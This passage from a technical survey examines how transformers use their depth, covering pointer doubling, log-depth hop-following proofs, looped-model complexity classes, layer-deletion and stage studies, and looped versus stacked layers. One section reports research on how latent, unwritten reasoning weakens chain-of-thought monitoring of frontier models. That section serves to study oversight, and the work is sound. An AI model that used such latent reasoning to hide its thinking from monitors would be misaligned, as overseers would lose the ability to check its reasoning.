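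Pointer doubling has uniform depth in the strict sense because every round applies the same rule, but later rounds move each pointer further. The first round adds one hop, the second adds two and the third adds four. Later loops that make more progress than earlier ones therefore do not necessarily have a different role.

Doubling also changes what the tests should find. The third node on the walk from 1 is node 2, but node 1's pointer goes from 4 to 7 to 8 and never takes the value 2. The model might therefore have followed the whole chain even if a logit lens or a probe at that position failed to find this bridge state. Under early stopping, the longest question the model can solve should double in length with each loop instead of growing by one hop.

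An ordinary language model reads the list from left to right, so it cannot use the later entry for node 4 when it computes the entry for node 1. One solution is to rebuild the table in extra positions after the list, using eight new positions for each round. Pause tokens could supply these positions.

### Following *k* hops with about log₂ *k* layers

*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) avoids that complication with a task in which every hop leads backwards in the text. To take one hop from a letter, the model finds the letter's previous occurrence and moves to the letter right after it. In the string "baebcabebdea", the last letter is *a*. The previous *a* has a *b* after it, so the one-hop answer is *b*. The *b* before that one has a *c* after it, so the two-hop answer is *c*. No hop depends on later letters, so the model can compute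 the hop from each position before it reaches the end of the string.

Sanford and colleagues prove that a decoder-only transformer can take *k* hops with ⌊log₂ *k*⌋ + 2 layers, where the brackets mean rounding down. Four hops therefore take 4 layers, eight take 5 and sixteen take 6. Roughly, the first two layers find each letter's single hop, and each later layer doubles the number of hops. The construction uses one attention head per layer, vectors whose width does not grow with the text, numbers with about log *n* bits, and no padding. However, it allows the calculation at each position to be an arbitrary function, which can differ between positions, and this is more freedom than a real feed-forward layer has.

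Whether even fewer layers could suffice depends on a conjecture about parallel computers. These consist of many machines, each with too little memory for the whole input, that exchange messages in rounds. The one-versus-two-cycle conjecture is that such machines need a number of rounds proportional to log *N* to tell one cycle of *N* nodes from two cycles of *N*/2 nodes. The arrows in the example form one cycle of eight nodes. Redirecting two of them, 2→1 and 6→8, would produce two cycles of four, although every node would still have one arrow in and one out. Sanford and colleagues show that these machines can simulate each transformer layer in a fixed number of rounds, so a very shallow transformer that solved the task would refute the conjecture. If the conjecture is true, the task requires depth proportional to log *k* when *k* grows as a power of the text length, up to its square root,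 and the model's width grows more slowly than *k*.

They also trained models on the task, with 2 to 6 layers and between 500,000 and 5 million parameters. Each text had 100 letters from a four-letter alphabet and came with a random *k* from 0 to 16. Given enough training, the four-layer model did well up to four hops, the five-layer model up to eight and the six-layer model up to sixteen, as the formula predicts. Wider models showed the same logarithmic pattern. The trained models' attention patterns closely matched the pointers that the construction would compute.

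These results are consistent with the timetable theorem, where *L* lookups require *L* + 1 layers in a small model, because the two tasks give earlier positions different information. In the letter task, earlier positions can double their pointers without using the question, but the timetable entries can't do this because they depend on the days, which come later in the text. Chen and colleagues make the same point with encoders, transformers in which every token can attend to the whole text. An encoder's timetable entries can attend to the days, so a small encoder needs a number of layers proportional only to log *L*.

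### Loops that grow with the length of the text

Doubling needs more depth as problems get longer, but a fixed stack of layers cannot add depth. A looped model can keep the same weights and run more loops on longer inputs.

In the shuffled cups example, each shuffle is a map from old places to new ones, and composing two neighbouring maps gives a single map with the same effect. Each round of composing halves the number of maps, so four rounds reduce sixteen shuffles to one. The same method works for any process with a fixed number of possible states that changes state with each symbol it reads. The patterns such processes can recognise are called regular languages. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that models can recognise these languages if their number of loops grows with the logarithm of the text length (recounted in Svete, Merrill and colleagues, *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*,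 2026). If TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, fixed-depth models cannot recognise all of them.

Svete and colleagues went further and worked out exactly which problems looped models can solve when the text ends in padding, such as pause tokens. Attention compares pairs of positions, so without padding one layer can do about *n*² comparisons at once, whereas a circuit of polynomial size might have *n*³ gates or more. If the number of padding symbols can grow as any power of *n*, the two match exactly:

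| Number of loops | Fixed precision | About log *n* bits, or more |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | AC⁰ | TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log *n* | AC¹ | TC¹ |
| Proportional to (log *n*)² | AC² | TC² |

The AC classes are like the TC classes but without threshold gates. In both, the superscript is the power of log *n* that limits how fast depth can grow. AC¹ and TC¹ both contain NC¹. AC⁰ circuits cannot tell whether a long string has an odd number of ones, which theorists proved in the 1980s without relying on an unproven conjecture.

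As the table shows, a model of fixed depth stays in TC⁰ whether it gets 50 pause tokens or *n*³, while looping takes it beyond TC⁰ if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. Once each position has about log *n* bits of storage in total, wider vectors make no difference, and neither does raising the precision beyond log *n* bits. The results hold for both ordinary attention and an idealised version that puts all its weight on the highest-scoring positions.

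The results also assume a rule linking the networks for different text lengths. Without one, the networks could contain answers that no program can compute. For example, Svete and colleagues note that the network for length *N* could have a built-in bit recording whether the *N*th computer program ever halts. They therefore require uniformity, meaning that a simple program with very little memory can write out the network for every length. For the looped models with log *n* bits, they also cover the strictest case, in which a single set of weights handles every length, although this version uses the idealised attention.

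Even a large number of loops probably has limits. Taken over all powers of log *n*, these classes make up NC, the problems that parallel computers can solve very quickly. Theorists expect, though this too is unproved, that some problems an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time are not in NC. Rearranging the computation would not shorten those much, and the number of loops would have to grow as a power of *n*.

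### Replacing written steps with loops

A model that writes out its reasoning also runs its layers repeatedly, passing on one token each time. Saunshi and colleagues use this similarity to prove that a looped model with scratchpad positions can imitate *T* steps of chain of thought in *T* loops. The simulation covers deterministic reasoning, without random sampling. The looped model has to compute what the other model would have written, but can keep the results as vectors.

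A model that both loops and writes tokens can replace written steps with loops at a fixed rate. Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, construct a model that loops *L* times for every token it writes. It simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by simulating a simpler machine that stores its data in queues. An existing construction writes one token for each step of the queue machine. In the new one, each loop performs a step, and the model writes only every *L*th state. With eight loops per token, 8,000 written steps become 1,000, and the model has to attend to a stretch of text an eighth as long.

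Every loop in this construction applies the same rule and performs exactly one step of the machine. Like pointer doubling, the construction has uniform depth, but each loop makes a constant amount of progress. The total number of steps stays the same, but most of them become invisible.

Zhou and Lu assume much less precision than the circuit results do. Neither the weights nor the number of bits per value grows with the length of the text or the number of loops. But the model begins with its input already stored in memory, arranged so that each loop finds the entries it needs from the corresponding loop at earlier positions. They do not prove that a model reading a prompt normally would arrange its memory this way, and their totals exclude the work of doing so. The number of loops per token also has a limit that depends on how much memory the imitated computer uses.

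### Loops and continuous thoughts

Loops can need fewer steps than written reasoning. Xu and Sato represent a calculation as a graph, with a node for each intermediate result and arrows to the results that depend on it. A model that writes its reasoning can work through the graph one node at a time, so the number of steps is proportional to the graph's size. Loops and continuous thoughts can evaluate all the nodes on a level together, so the number of steps is proportional to the graph's depth. For example, combining 16 shuffles in pairs produces 15 results on 4 levels.

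With log *n* bits of precision and a number of steps proportional to (log *n*)ᵏ, models that use loops or continuous thoughts can solve exactly the problems in TCᵏ, while models that write out their reasoning can solve only problems in TCᵏ⁻¹. For *k* = 1, a model that writes about log *n* tokens can solve only problems in TC⁰, because there are only polynomially many possible texts of that length and a shallow circuit can check them all in parallel. The gap between latent and written reasoning exists only if TCᵏ is strictly larger than TCᵏ⁻¹, which is also unproved.

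Sanford and colleagues found a similar limit without relying on a conjecture, though only for one-layer models. Such a model needs at least *k* written steps to follow *k* hops in their letter task, unless its size is at least roughly *n*/*k*⁶. A deeper model could double the number of hops it covers with each layer.

Xu and Sato's comparison counts steps, not the arithmetic in each step. A loop recalculates the vectors for the whole text, whereas a written step processes one new token and reuses stored results. They argue that the waiting time is similar, because writing leaves much of the hardware idle while it fetches those results from memory. A model that reasons in writing can also pick its words at random, which lets it estimate how many solutions some problems have when deterministic latent reasoning would need an intractable exact count.

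Loops and continuous thoughts are equal here only because Xu and Sato allow the vectors to grow as a power of *n*. They also allow a different network for each input length. At a realistic width, the two differ in how much they can carry forward. A looped model updates the vector at every position, so it can spread a table of pointers over the whole text and double the reach of every pointer in each loop. A continuous thought passes on a single vector. Earlier positions cannot attend to it, so the reach of any pointers stored at those positions is never doubled again.

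The table needed for pointer doubling can quickly outgrow that single vector. For 1,000 nodes, the table takes about 10,000 bits, because each pointer takes about 10. A vector of 768 16-bit numbers has 12,288 bits, so the table would barely fit even with perfect packing. A million nodes would need 20 million bits. A continuous thought can still hold the current node and move it forward, and the layers within each pass might cover several hops. But models of ordinary width may not be able to use the same shortcuts, even though the two designs are formally equal.

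### What training finds

All the positive results above show only that suitable weights exist. The proofs usually rely on weights designed by hand, and training that starts from random weights may never reach them. Sanford and colleagues describe a theory of how models learn such solutions as an open question. Zhou and Lu, who ran no experiments, suspect that their construction would be hard to learn when each token covers many loops, because ordinary training scores only the tokens a model writes and would not check the states in between.

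Existence results also cannot show whether a model uses its depth uniformly or in distinct stages. An ordinary model can have the same weights in every layer, so it can carry out any looped solution of the same depth, but it can also use different layers for different jobs. Given enough loops, a looped model might follow one hop per loop with one set of weights, or double the number of hops covered with each loop using another.

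In the letter task, a six-layer model that followed one hop at a time would need two layers to find the first hop and one for each hop after that, so it could follow only five. The trained models could therefore handle sixteen hops only through a shortcut such as doubling. Saunshi and colleagues likewise trained a single layer looped six times that answered 99.5% of 32-hop questions correctly, although the construction would use seven layers for them. Tight depth limits push training towards shortcuts, which a model with more loops than hops doesn't need.

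## Whether the layers of an ordinary model do different jobs

Each layer of an ordinary transformer has its own weights, so training could give every layer a different job or give dozens of layers nearly the same job. Researchers have looked for signs of both in models trained on general text, mainly by removing layers, changing their order and measuring what each one adds to the residual stream. The main arguments for distinct stages and for uniform depth rest on similar measurements, which agree more than the conclusions drawn from them suggest.

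### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tried two interventions on four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, with 12 to 48 layers each. They either deleted a layer, so that the residual stream passed it by unchanged, or swapped two neighbouring layers. They then compared the altered model's predictions with the original's on a million tokens of general text.

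Deleting the first layer, or swapping it with the second, ruined the model's predictions by spreading probability over a very large number of tokens. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in the Pythia models but much less in GPT-2. When the layers in between were altered, models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy, and those with more layers were less affected. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* had already reported that deleting any single layer except the first barely affected how well a model predicted text.

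Swapping two adjacent middle layers did less harm than deleting one, which Lad and colleagues take as evidence that some of the layers' operations commute. If every layer needed the previous layer's finished output, swapping neighbours should be very harmful. But neighbours that do unrelated jobs can commute too, and a model divided into long stages would also tolerate most swaps. If layers 5 to 12 shared one job, for example, only two of the swaps involving them (4 with 5, and 12 with 13) would exchange layers with different jobs.

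The middle layers may still do necessary work despite this robustness. Many tokens in general text are easy to predict, so an average over a million of them can hide worse performance on harder tasks. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, report that other researchers removed half of a model's layers with little effect on its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but that doing so harmed its mathematics. Mathematics was the notable exception in all the studies of this kind that they reviewed.

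### Four stages of inference

Lad and colleagues infer four stages, mostly from measurements other than the deletions and swaps. In the first layers, attention is weighted towards the five preceding tokens, and they conclude that the model is joining word pieces into words and names. For example, one attention head in a Pythia model carries information from the earlier pieces of a four-token word to its last piece. The model then builds up features, such as facts about the people and places in the text, until about the middle of the stack. Other researchers have recovered such facts with probes, with growing accuracy over these layers, while the logit lens shows little progress towards predicting the next token.

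From about the middle layer, the logit lens's output moves quickly towards the model's final prediction. Lad and colleagues link this change to individual feed-forward neurons. Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the unembedding gives its direct effect on every token's score. "Prediction neurons" greatly raise the scores of a few tokens, and "suppression neurons" greatly lower the scores of a few. Prediction neurons are most common about 85% of the way through the model. Suppression neurons outnumber them in the last few layers, where the model seems to remove leftover features and adjust its confidence.

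They suggest that the prediction neurons work as an ensemble, with many neurons each contributing a little to the prediction. To test this, they trained probes to predict from neurons' activity whether the next token would be "ing", and probes that used several neurons did better than probes that used one. This is weak support, because a classifier with more inputs usually does better whether or not the model itself combines those inputs.

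Lad and colleagues caution that the stages have fuzzy boundaries and can overlap, and that averages over many tokens may hide how a model treats a particular kind of token. Several measurements change at similar depths, but Lad and colleagues did not test for a double dissociation between the stages.

### Mixing, compression and refinement

A later account ties the stages to a feature of the residual stream. In the middle layers of many models, the vector at the first token, often a beginning-of-text marker, becomes hundreds or thousands of times longer than the others. Most attention heads then put much of their weight on that token, a pattern known as an attention sink. The values they read from it are close to zero, so these heads add almost nothing, and information largely stops moving between tokens.

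Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, divide the layers into three phases by the growth and decline of this vector. In roughly the first 20% of layers, attention is broad and mixes information from many tokens. From 20% to 85%, the large vector is present and mixing is limited. In the last 15%, the other vectors catch up in length and attention narrows, often to the current token or the one before it. Each model has a fixed layer at which the large vector appears whatever the input, which is layer 5 in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model.

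They call the middle phase compression because of a measure called matrix-based entropy. Stack the vectors of all the tokens into a matrix and let σ₁, σ₂ and so on be its singular values, which measure how much of the matrix lies along each of its main directions. Then

*H* = −Σ *p*ⱼ log *p*ⱼ, where *p*ⱼ = σⱼ² / Σ σᵢ².

The entropy is low when one direction dominates, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that a single very long vector makes one direction dominate. If a text's first token has a vector of length 1,000 and the other 100 tokens have vectors of length 1, the squared lengths are 1,000,000 for the first token and 100 for the rest combined. One direction must therefore account for at least 99.99% of the total.

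By the same calculation, entropy would fall just as far if the 100 ordinary vectors had not changed at all, so low entropy does not show that the model is condensing the content of the text. Their probes provide better evidence for a separate middle phase. Linear probes on multiple-choice questions did best between 25% and 75% of the way up the model, then declined. When the model had to answer the questions early through the logit lens, accuracy in the larger models stayed flat until 40–60% of the way up and then rose steeply. A simple classifier can therefore use the information well before the model has turned it into an answer.

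They also found what causes the phase. When they removed only the first layer's feed-forward contribution to the first token in Llama 3 8B, entropy stayed near 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02, and the share of heads acting as sinks fell from at least 85% to zero. This explains how the phase arises, but a model might still answer well without it. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) found the same three phases in a standard transformer and suggests that two changes to the architecture, letting the model regulate attention's output at every layer and blending information across layers, may reduce the need for a separate compression phase. If so, the middle phase is partly a product of the usual design rather than something language requires.

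Attention sinks also affect whether models leave some of their depth unused. An attention head that attends mostly to the first token is nearly idle, though the feed-forward part of the same layer can still contribute. Sink strength in the middle layers varies with the prompt, so a head that is idle on one text may be active on another. A researcher who tested only one kind of text could wrongly conclude that the head is useless.

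### What each layer adds

Csordás and colleagues asked whether deeper models use their extra layers to combine results in ways a shallow model could not, or only spread the same work over more layers. They mainly studied the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B, but also tested other Llama models and Qwen 3. Unless they state otherwise, their results come from ten random questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

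They began with the size of each layer's contribution. If *h* is the residual stream entering a layer, and *a* and *m* are the vectors that its attention and feed-forward parts add, the relative contribution is

‖*a* + *m*‖ / ‖*h*‖,

where the bars denote length. In Llama 3.1 70B, this stayed fairly steady through the first half, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again in the last few layers. The direction of the contributions changed at the same point. Through most of the first half, layers tended to add vectors that pointed against the existing stream, partly erasing it. In the second half, they mostly strengthened what was already there.

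If a layer's addition is small relative to the residual stream, that is poor evidence on its own that the layer matters little. The same addition is a smaller fraction of the stream as the stream grows, and a small addition can still decide between two close answers.

### Skipping a layer

The next test was causal. Csordás and colleagues ran a prompt normally, ran it again with layer *s* skipped, and measured how much this changed what each later layer added. Writing *c* for a later layer's normal contribution and *c′* for its contribution after the skip, the change is

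‖*c* − *c′*‖ / ‖*c*‖.

Each effect was measured by its largest value over all tokens and prompts, so that a layer needed only occasionally would still show up. Skipping a layer in the first half often changed what later layers did. Skipping one in the second half had much less effect on later layers, yet it affected the model's output about as strongly as skipping an earlier layer. The late layers therefore contribute to the output but make little use of each other's results.

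This finding matters for serial depth because if twenty layers each add their own adjustment without using the others' results, the model could in principle compute all twenty at once. Such layers still contribute and make the model larger, but they don't lengthen its chain of reasoning, so much of the serial depth they offer goes unused. The finding also fits Lad and colleagues' idea of an ensemble, because the order of independent votes doesn't matter. This would explain why swapping neighbouring layers does so little harm.

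To isolate a layer's effect on future tokens, Csordás and colleagues varied the test by skipping the layer only up to a chosen position in the text and measuring the changes after it. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect on later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. They conclude that these second-half layers refine the current prediction rather than compute intermediate results for later use. Part of the decline is unavoidable, because a layer's result can reach later tokens only through attention in the layers above it, and a late layer has few layers above it. But that alone would not explain a sharp drop near the middle. The logit lens predictions also began to approach the model's final prediction at about the same depth.

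### Harder questions and deeper layers

If a model solves a problem step by step within one pass, problems with more steps should make use of later layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect *e* on later computation:

*d* = Σ *l* · *e*ₗ / Σ *e*ₗ.

The score is the average layer number, weighted by each layer's effect. In a four-layer model with effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1, it is (4 + 6 + 6 + 4) / 10 = 2. If the effects are 1, 2, 3 and 4, it rises to 3. The score did not rise with difficulty in MATH, a set of competition problems, or with the number of hops in MQuAKE, a set of factual questions. The test used 20 random problems at each difficulty level and 20 questions at each number of hops.

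Another test, run on single prompts, replaced one token's state at one layer with an average state, which contains almost no information about that token, to see whether the answer changed. If a model works through a chain of additions step by step, replacing a later number should continue to affect the answer until a later layer. In Llama, replacing any of the numbers stopped affecting the answer at about the same depth, near the middle of the model. Qwen 3 models used more of their layers, but they also used no more for the later steps. Results for two-hop factual questions were less clear.

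These results are the strongest evidence against composition, the use of one step's result as the input to the next, but they are null results from small samples. A chain that needs two more layers out of 80 would hardly change an average over all of them, and 20 problems may be too few to detect so small a shift. Difficulty ratings are also only a rough guide to how many steps must happen in sequence, because a competition problem can have a short solution and still be hard if its trick is difficult to spot.

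### A stretched model can still have stages

In their final comparison, Csordás and colleagues tried to predict the hidden states of a large model from those of a small one. They used the 1.5-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5 and trained a separate linear map *f* for every pair of layers, which took 80 days of computing on one graphics processor or the equivalent. For each pair they measured the relative error

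‖*h*_large − *f*(*h*_small)‖ / ‖*h*_large‖.

Layers at the same relative depth matched best. For example, a layer halfway up the small model best predicted one about halfway up the large model. Csordás and colleagues infer that the large model is a stretched version of the small one, taking smaller steps towards the same result. They acknowledge that one pair of models is limited evidence for this.

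Distinct stages would also produce this pattern. If both models mix tokens in their first fifth and refine a prediction in their last part, layers at the same relative depth will do similar work. The comparison is evidence that the larger model's extra layers do not introduce a new kind of computation, but those layers may lengthen every stage, so the comparison does not show that the layers within either model are alike.

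The three accounts in fact describe a similar sequence:

| Part of the stack | Lad and colleagues | Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | Csordás and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layers | Word pieces become words and names | Broad mixing of tokens | Context from neighbouring tokens comes in |
| Up to the middle | Features build up | Mixing nearly stops | Layers build on earlier results |
| After the middle | Many neurons vote on the next token | Limited mixing continues to about 85% | Mostly independent refinements |
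| Last layers | Suppression neurons sharpen the prediction | Vectors even out and attention narrows | Contributions grow again |

All three find an important change near the middle. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues put their last boundary at 85% of depth, but they also find that the ordinary vectors begin to grow at 40–60%. If the first half of a stack builds up information and the second half refines a prediction, the stack has at least two stages. Within the second half, neighbouring layers seem to do similar work, so this part is closer to uniform depth.

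The division varies between models. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers seem to collect information without using one another's results from earlier tokens. A single layer, at around layer 40, brings most of this information forward to later tokens. This model uses all its layers, and the later ones contribute more than the early ones. Blayney and colleagues report that Llama-type models can mix tokens heavily in the middle layers as well as the early ones, and that looped models often repeat such stages within each loop.

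More layers help, even if models use them inefficiently. Csordás and colleagues found that, among 132 base models on a public leaderboard, deeper models scored better even after controlling for width. This might be because deeper models divide the same work into smaller adjustments, which could make their predictions more accurate.

### Following several hops in one pass

Csordás and colleagues conclude that the models use their depth inefficiently and do not divide a problem into parts, solve the parts and combine the results. But experiments with small models show that a transformer can learn to do this within one pass, at least for chains of facts.

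Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on invented facts such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert". The model had to answer questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" without writing down the bridge state, Robert. Unlike the arrows in the eight-node puzzle, these facts never appear in the question, so the model has to store them in its weights. The largest version had 500 people and 20 relations, and the questions took two, three or four hops.

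With enough training, the model answered new four-hop questions with 100% accuracy. Probes could read all four people along the chain at the last token before the answer. To check that the model was using them, Yao and colleagues patched in the state at that token, one layer at a time, from a question with a different person at one hop and the same people at the others. They measured the drop in the probability of the right answer:

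effect = *P*(normal run) − *P*(patched run).

On average over 3,000 questions, changing the person at the first hop had its largest effect in layer 1 and little effect in higher layers. Changing the person at the second hop mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3, and later hops mattered in successively higher layers. This is clear causal evidence that the model composes the hops across layers.

Each of these layers looks up the next person in the chain, but they may store different facts. Yao and colleagues arranged the people in five levels, and every question started at the bottom level and moved up one level per hop. A layer that takes the second hop therefore only needs facts about people on the second level. Facts in ordinary text have no such order, so one question may need to look up Robert's teacher at the first hop and another at the third.

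A model whose layers each have their own weights may store a fact in a layer that runs before the fact is needed. Suppose layer 10 stores the fact that William is Robert's teacher, but the model does not identify Robert until layer 15. Information cannot return to layer 10 in the same pass, so the model cannot combine the two facts, though it contains both, unless a higher layer holds another copy of the fact about William. Yao and colleagues cite *Hopping too late*, a 2024 study of two-hop questions by Biran and colleagues, as earlier evidence that models find the people in a chain layer by layer. Csordás and colleagues point out that sharing layers makes knowledge from early layers available later, which is one reason to expect looping to help.

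### How many layers and how much training each hop needs

Yao and colleagues also trained shallower models on a smaller set of facts. Accuracy depended strongly on the number of layers:

| Questions | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hops | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| Three hops | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| Four hops | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

To exceed 90%, the models needed three layers for two hops, four for three hops and five for four hops. A step-by-step search would also require one extra layer per hop, but the range is too short to establish the pattern for longer chains. Sanford and colleagues' doubling formula, which they derived for a different task, would give three, three and four layers, at most one fewer in each case. Doubling is also less attractive here because a model that took two hops at once would need an answer for every pair of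 relations, which means 400 combinations in the larger dataset instead of 20 single relations.

Yao and colleagues prove that for some sets of relations, the number of layers must grow in proportion to the number of hops *k*:

*L* ≥ *k* / (8*pdH*),

where *p* is the number of bits per value, *d* the width and *H* the number of attention heads. The question lists its relations before it names the starting person. The early tokens must therefore pass on enough information to distinguish all the possible chains of relations, and the number of different chains can grow exponentially with *k*. The proof assumes that where the model attends does not depend on the starting person, and Yao and colleagues leave open whether the result holds without this assumption.

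Like Chen and colleagues' theorem, the bound is too weak to explain how real models behave. For a model with the width of the smallest GPT-2, 12 heads and 16-bit numbers, 8*pdH* is 1,179,648, so the bound would not require a second layer until a question had more than a million hops. The measured need for an extra layer at three or four hops must have another cause, such as which solutions training can find.

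The amount of training data needed was the larger obstacle. In the larger dataset, 20,000 questions were enough to learn two hops, but three hops took 200,000 and four took 2 million. A model trained on 1 million four-hop questions got only 6.3% right. The main cause was the number of possible combinations, since each person at the bottom level is the starting point for 20⁴ = 160,000 chains of four relations. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation at each of the first two hops, 20,000 four-hop questions were enough. Teaching shorter chains first also cut the number of four-hop questions needed, from 2 million to 100,000.

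This may explain why Csordás and colleagues found so little composition in Llama and Qwen. General text may contain too few examples of most combinations to teach a model to chain facts reliably. Their experiments also suggest that training matters. In small transformers they trained from scratch on arithmetic, later steps of a calculation did use deeper layers, especially when the models were trained to predict only the answers and not the questions. They judged this by eye from four examples. Fine-tuning a pretrained Llama model on the same arithmetic made only a slight difference, limited to the last one or two tokens before the answer.

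### What frontier models can do without writing

The models in these experiments are old or small by current standards, and the newest systems can solve much harder problems without written steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let overseers monitor AI systems are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

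One of its tests measures how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing out its working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take strong competition students an estimated 40 minutes. The best earlier model AISI tested could only solve problems that would take them about 6 minutes.

These times measure how hard the problems are for people. A student may spend most of the 40 minutes looking for an approach that a model recognises at once, so the rise from 6 minutes to 40 doesn't mean that GPT-6 Astra performs nearly seven times as many operations in sequence. But the rise does make it much harder to defend the general claim that language models cannot combine intermediate results within a pass. At the very least, results from Llama 3.1 don't show the limit of what current models can do.

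In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models reason better without written steps when their initial training leaves them better at predicting text, and that some changes to the architecture also help. They expect written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models improve.

Either better training or looping could explain GPT-6 Astra's result without a large increase in the number of layers. Better training might teach a model to chain results through layers that earlier models used only for small refinements, and looping would let it apply the same stored knowledge more than once. It is unclear from the model's answers alone which explanation is correct. Researchers would have to run tests like those of Csordás and Yao on the model itself, which outsiders cannot do without access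 to its hidden states.

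## Repeating the same layers compared with stacking different ones

Researchers can test whether layers need to differ by training a model that loops a block of *k* layers *L* times, written *k* ⊗ *L*, and comparing it with two baselines. A stack of *kL* different layers has the same serial depth but *L* times as many layer weights. The original *k* layers, run once, have the same weights but only 1/*L* of the depth. If 2 ⊗ 6 does much better than two layers run once, the model is using the added loops. If it also does as well as twelve different layers, the task did not require the weights of the other ten.

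### What to hold equal

A second pass through a layer takes as much arithmetic as a pass through a new one, so a looped model and an unlooped one can't match in both parameters and computation. A typical example is the looped model in *Closing the Loop* (2026), which has 24 layers and 1.4 billion parameters, trains with four loops and can answer after three. An unlooped model that uses the same amount of arithmetic to run as three loops has 72 layers and 3.9 billion parameters. Training the looped model takes about 4 times as much arithmetic as training its 24 layers without loops, and 1.4 times as much as training the 72-layer model. The looped model could therefore beat the unlooped 24-layer model because of its extra computation, or lose to the 72-layer model because it has fewer parameters.

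The amount of training text matters too, because a model that uses less compute per token can be trained on more text with the same total compute. *There Is No Free Loop* (2026) continued the training of the small Qwen3.5 model with and without a loop. When both versions were trained on the same text, the looped one predicted new text better from about 0.5 billion tokens onwards. But it used about 1.25 times as much compute per token, measured by the number of layers run. After 5 billion tokens, it still predicted new text less well than an unlooped version trained on 1.25 times as many tokens.

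Comparing the two models at equal training compute is the right test for deciding which one to build. Equal depth is more informative about whether layers must perform different functions, because the models then differ mainly in whether their layers can have different weights.

### Puzzles that need depth but few weights

Saunshi and colleagues made both comparisons on three kinds of puzzle. In the first, models added as many as 32 three-digit numbers without writing out any steps. The second was the letter-hopping task that Sanford and colleagues had studied, which has four possible answers. The third used symbolic versions of school maths problems with arithmetic modulo 7, so guessing succeeds about 14% of the time.

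| | Adding 32 numbers | 32 hops | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, run once | 0.0% | 49.0% | 24.5% |
| One layer, looped to full depth | 99.6% | 99.5% | 73.2% |
| Different layers, full depth | 100.0% | 99.6% | 73.2% |

Full depth was 12 layers for addition, 6 for hops and 8 for maths. The first two columns are strong evidence that these tasks need depth but hardly any weights beyond those of a single layer. They also show that the models use the loops.

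In the maths column, the tie at eight layers is little evidence about whether later layers need their own weights, because four different layers already scored 71.3%, which was most of the benefit of depth.

### Reasoning and memory in language models

General text requires a model to know facts as well as follow procedures. Researchers usually measure how well a model predicts text by its loss, which is the average of −ln *p* over many tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Loss is measured in nats, which are like bits but use the natural logarithm, so one nat is about 1.44 bits. A model whose loss is 0.10 nats lower than another's gives the correct token about 1.1 times the probability on geometric average, since *e*^0.10 ≈ 1.105.

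Saunshi and colleagues trained a 24-layer model with a billion parameters on 250 billion tokens, along with looped and shallower versions. They reported perplexity (*e* raised to the loss), which the table below converts to loss in nats. Closed-book questions test facts the model has memorised, while open-book questions come with a passage that contains the answer. The reasoning primitives are small exercises such as "Given a=1, b=2, c=a, d=b, what is d?"

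| | Loss | Closed-book | Open-book | Maths word problems | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 different layers | 2.00 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 layers looped twice | 2.07 | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 12 layers once | 2.10 | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 4 layers looped six times | 2.17 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |
| 4 layers once | 2.31 | 1.8 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |

To compare the columns, they calculated how much of the gap between the shallow model and the deep one looping closes:

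(looped − shallow) / (deep − shallow).

For four layers looped six times, this is 52% on closed-book questions, 61% on open-book questions, 77% on maths and 133% on the primitives. The first two figures are close, so the evidence for a contrast between memory and reasoning comes mostly from maths and the primitives. The percentage can also be misleadingly high. For the 12-layer model it reaches 282% on maths, partly because the deep model beats the shallow one by only 2.6 points there.

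A second analysis avoids that problem by comparing models at points in training where their losses were equal. The looped models then did better on open-book questions and maths but no better on closed-book questions, so their advantage was specific to tasks that involve reasoning.

The result for the primitives has held up better than the one for maths. In *From Growing to Looping*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026) trained larger models of the same depth. The model that looped its middle layers scored 39.9% on the primitives, against 34.6% for the model with 24 different layers, but only 6.9% on maths word problems, against 13.6%.

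### Storing facts and using them

Zhu and colleagues, who built the looped model family Ouro, tested storage and use separately. To test storage, they invented biographies of 20,000 to 500,000 people, each with a birth date, a university, an employer and two other attributes. They trained small models on these biographies and used the loss on the attributes to estimate how many bits each model had memorised. Models with one loop and models with four both stored about 2 bits per parameter, so looping does not increase the number of facts a model can store. A looped model with half the layer weights of an unlooped model of equal depth should therefore store roughly half as many facts, which would explain the weak closed-book scores.

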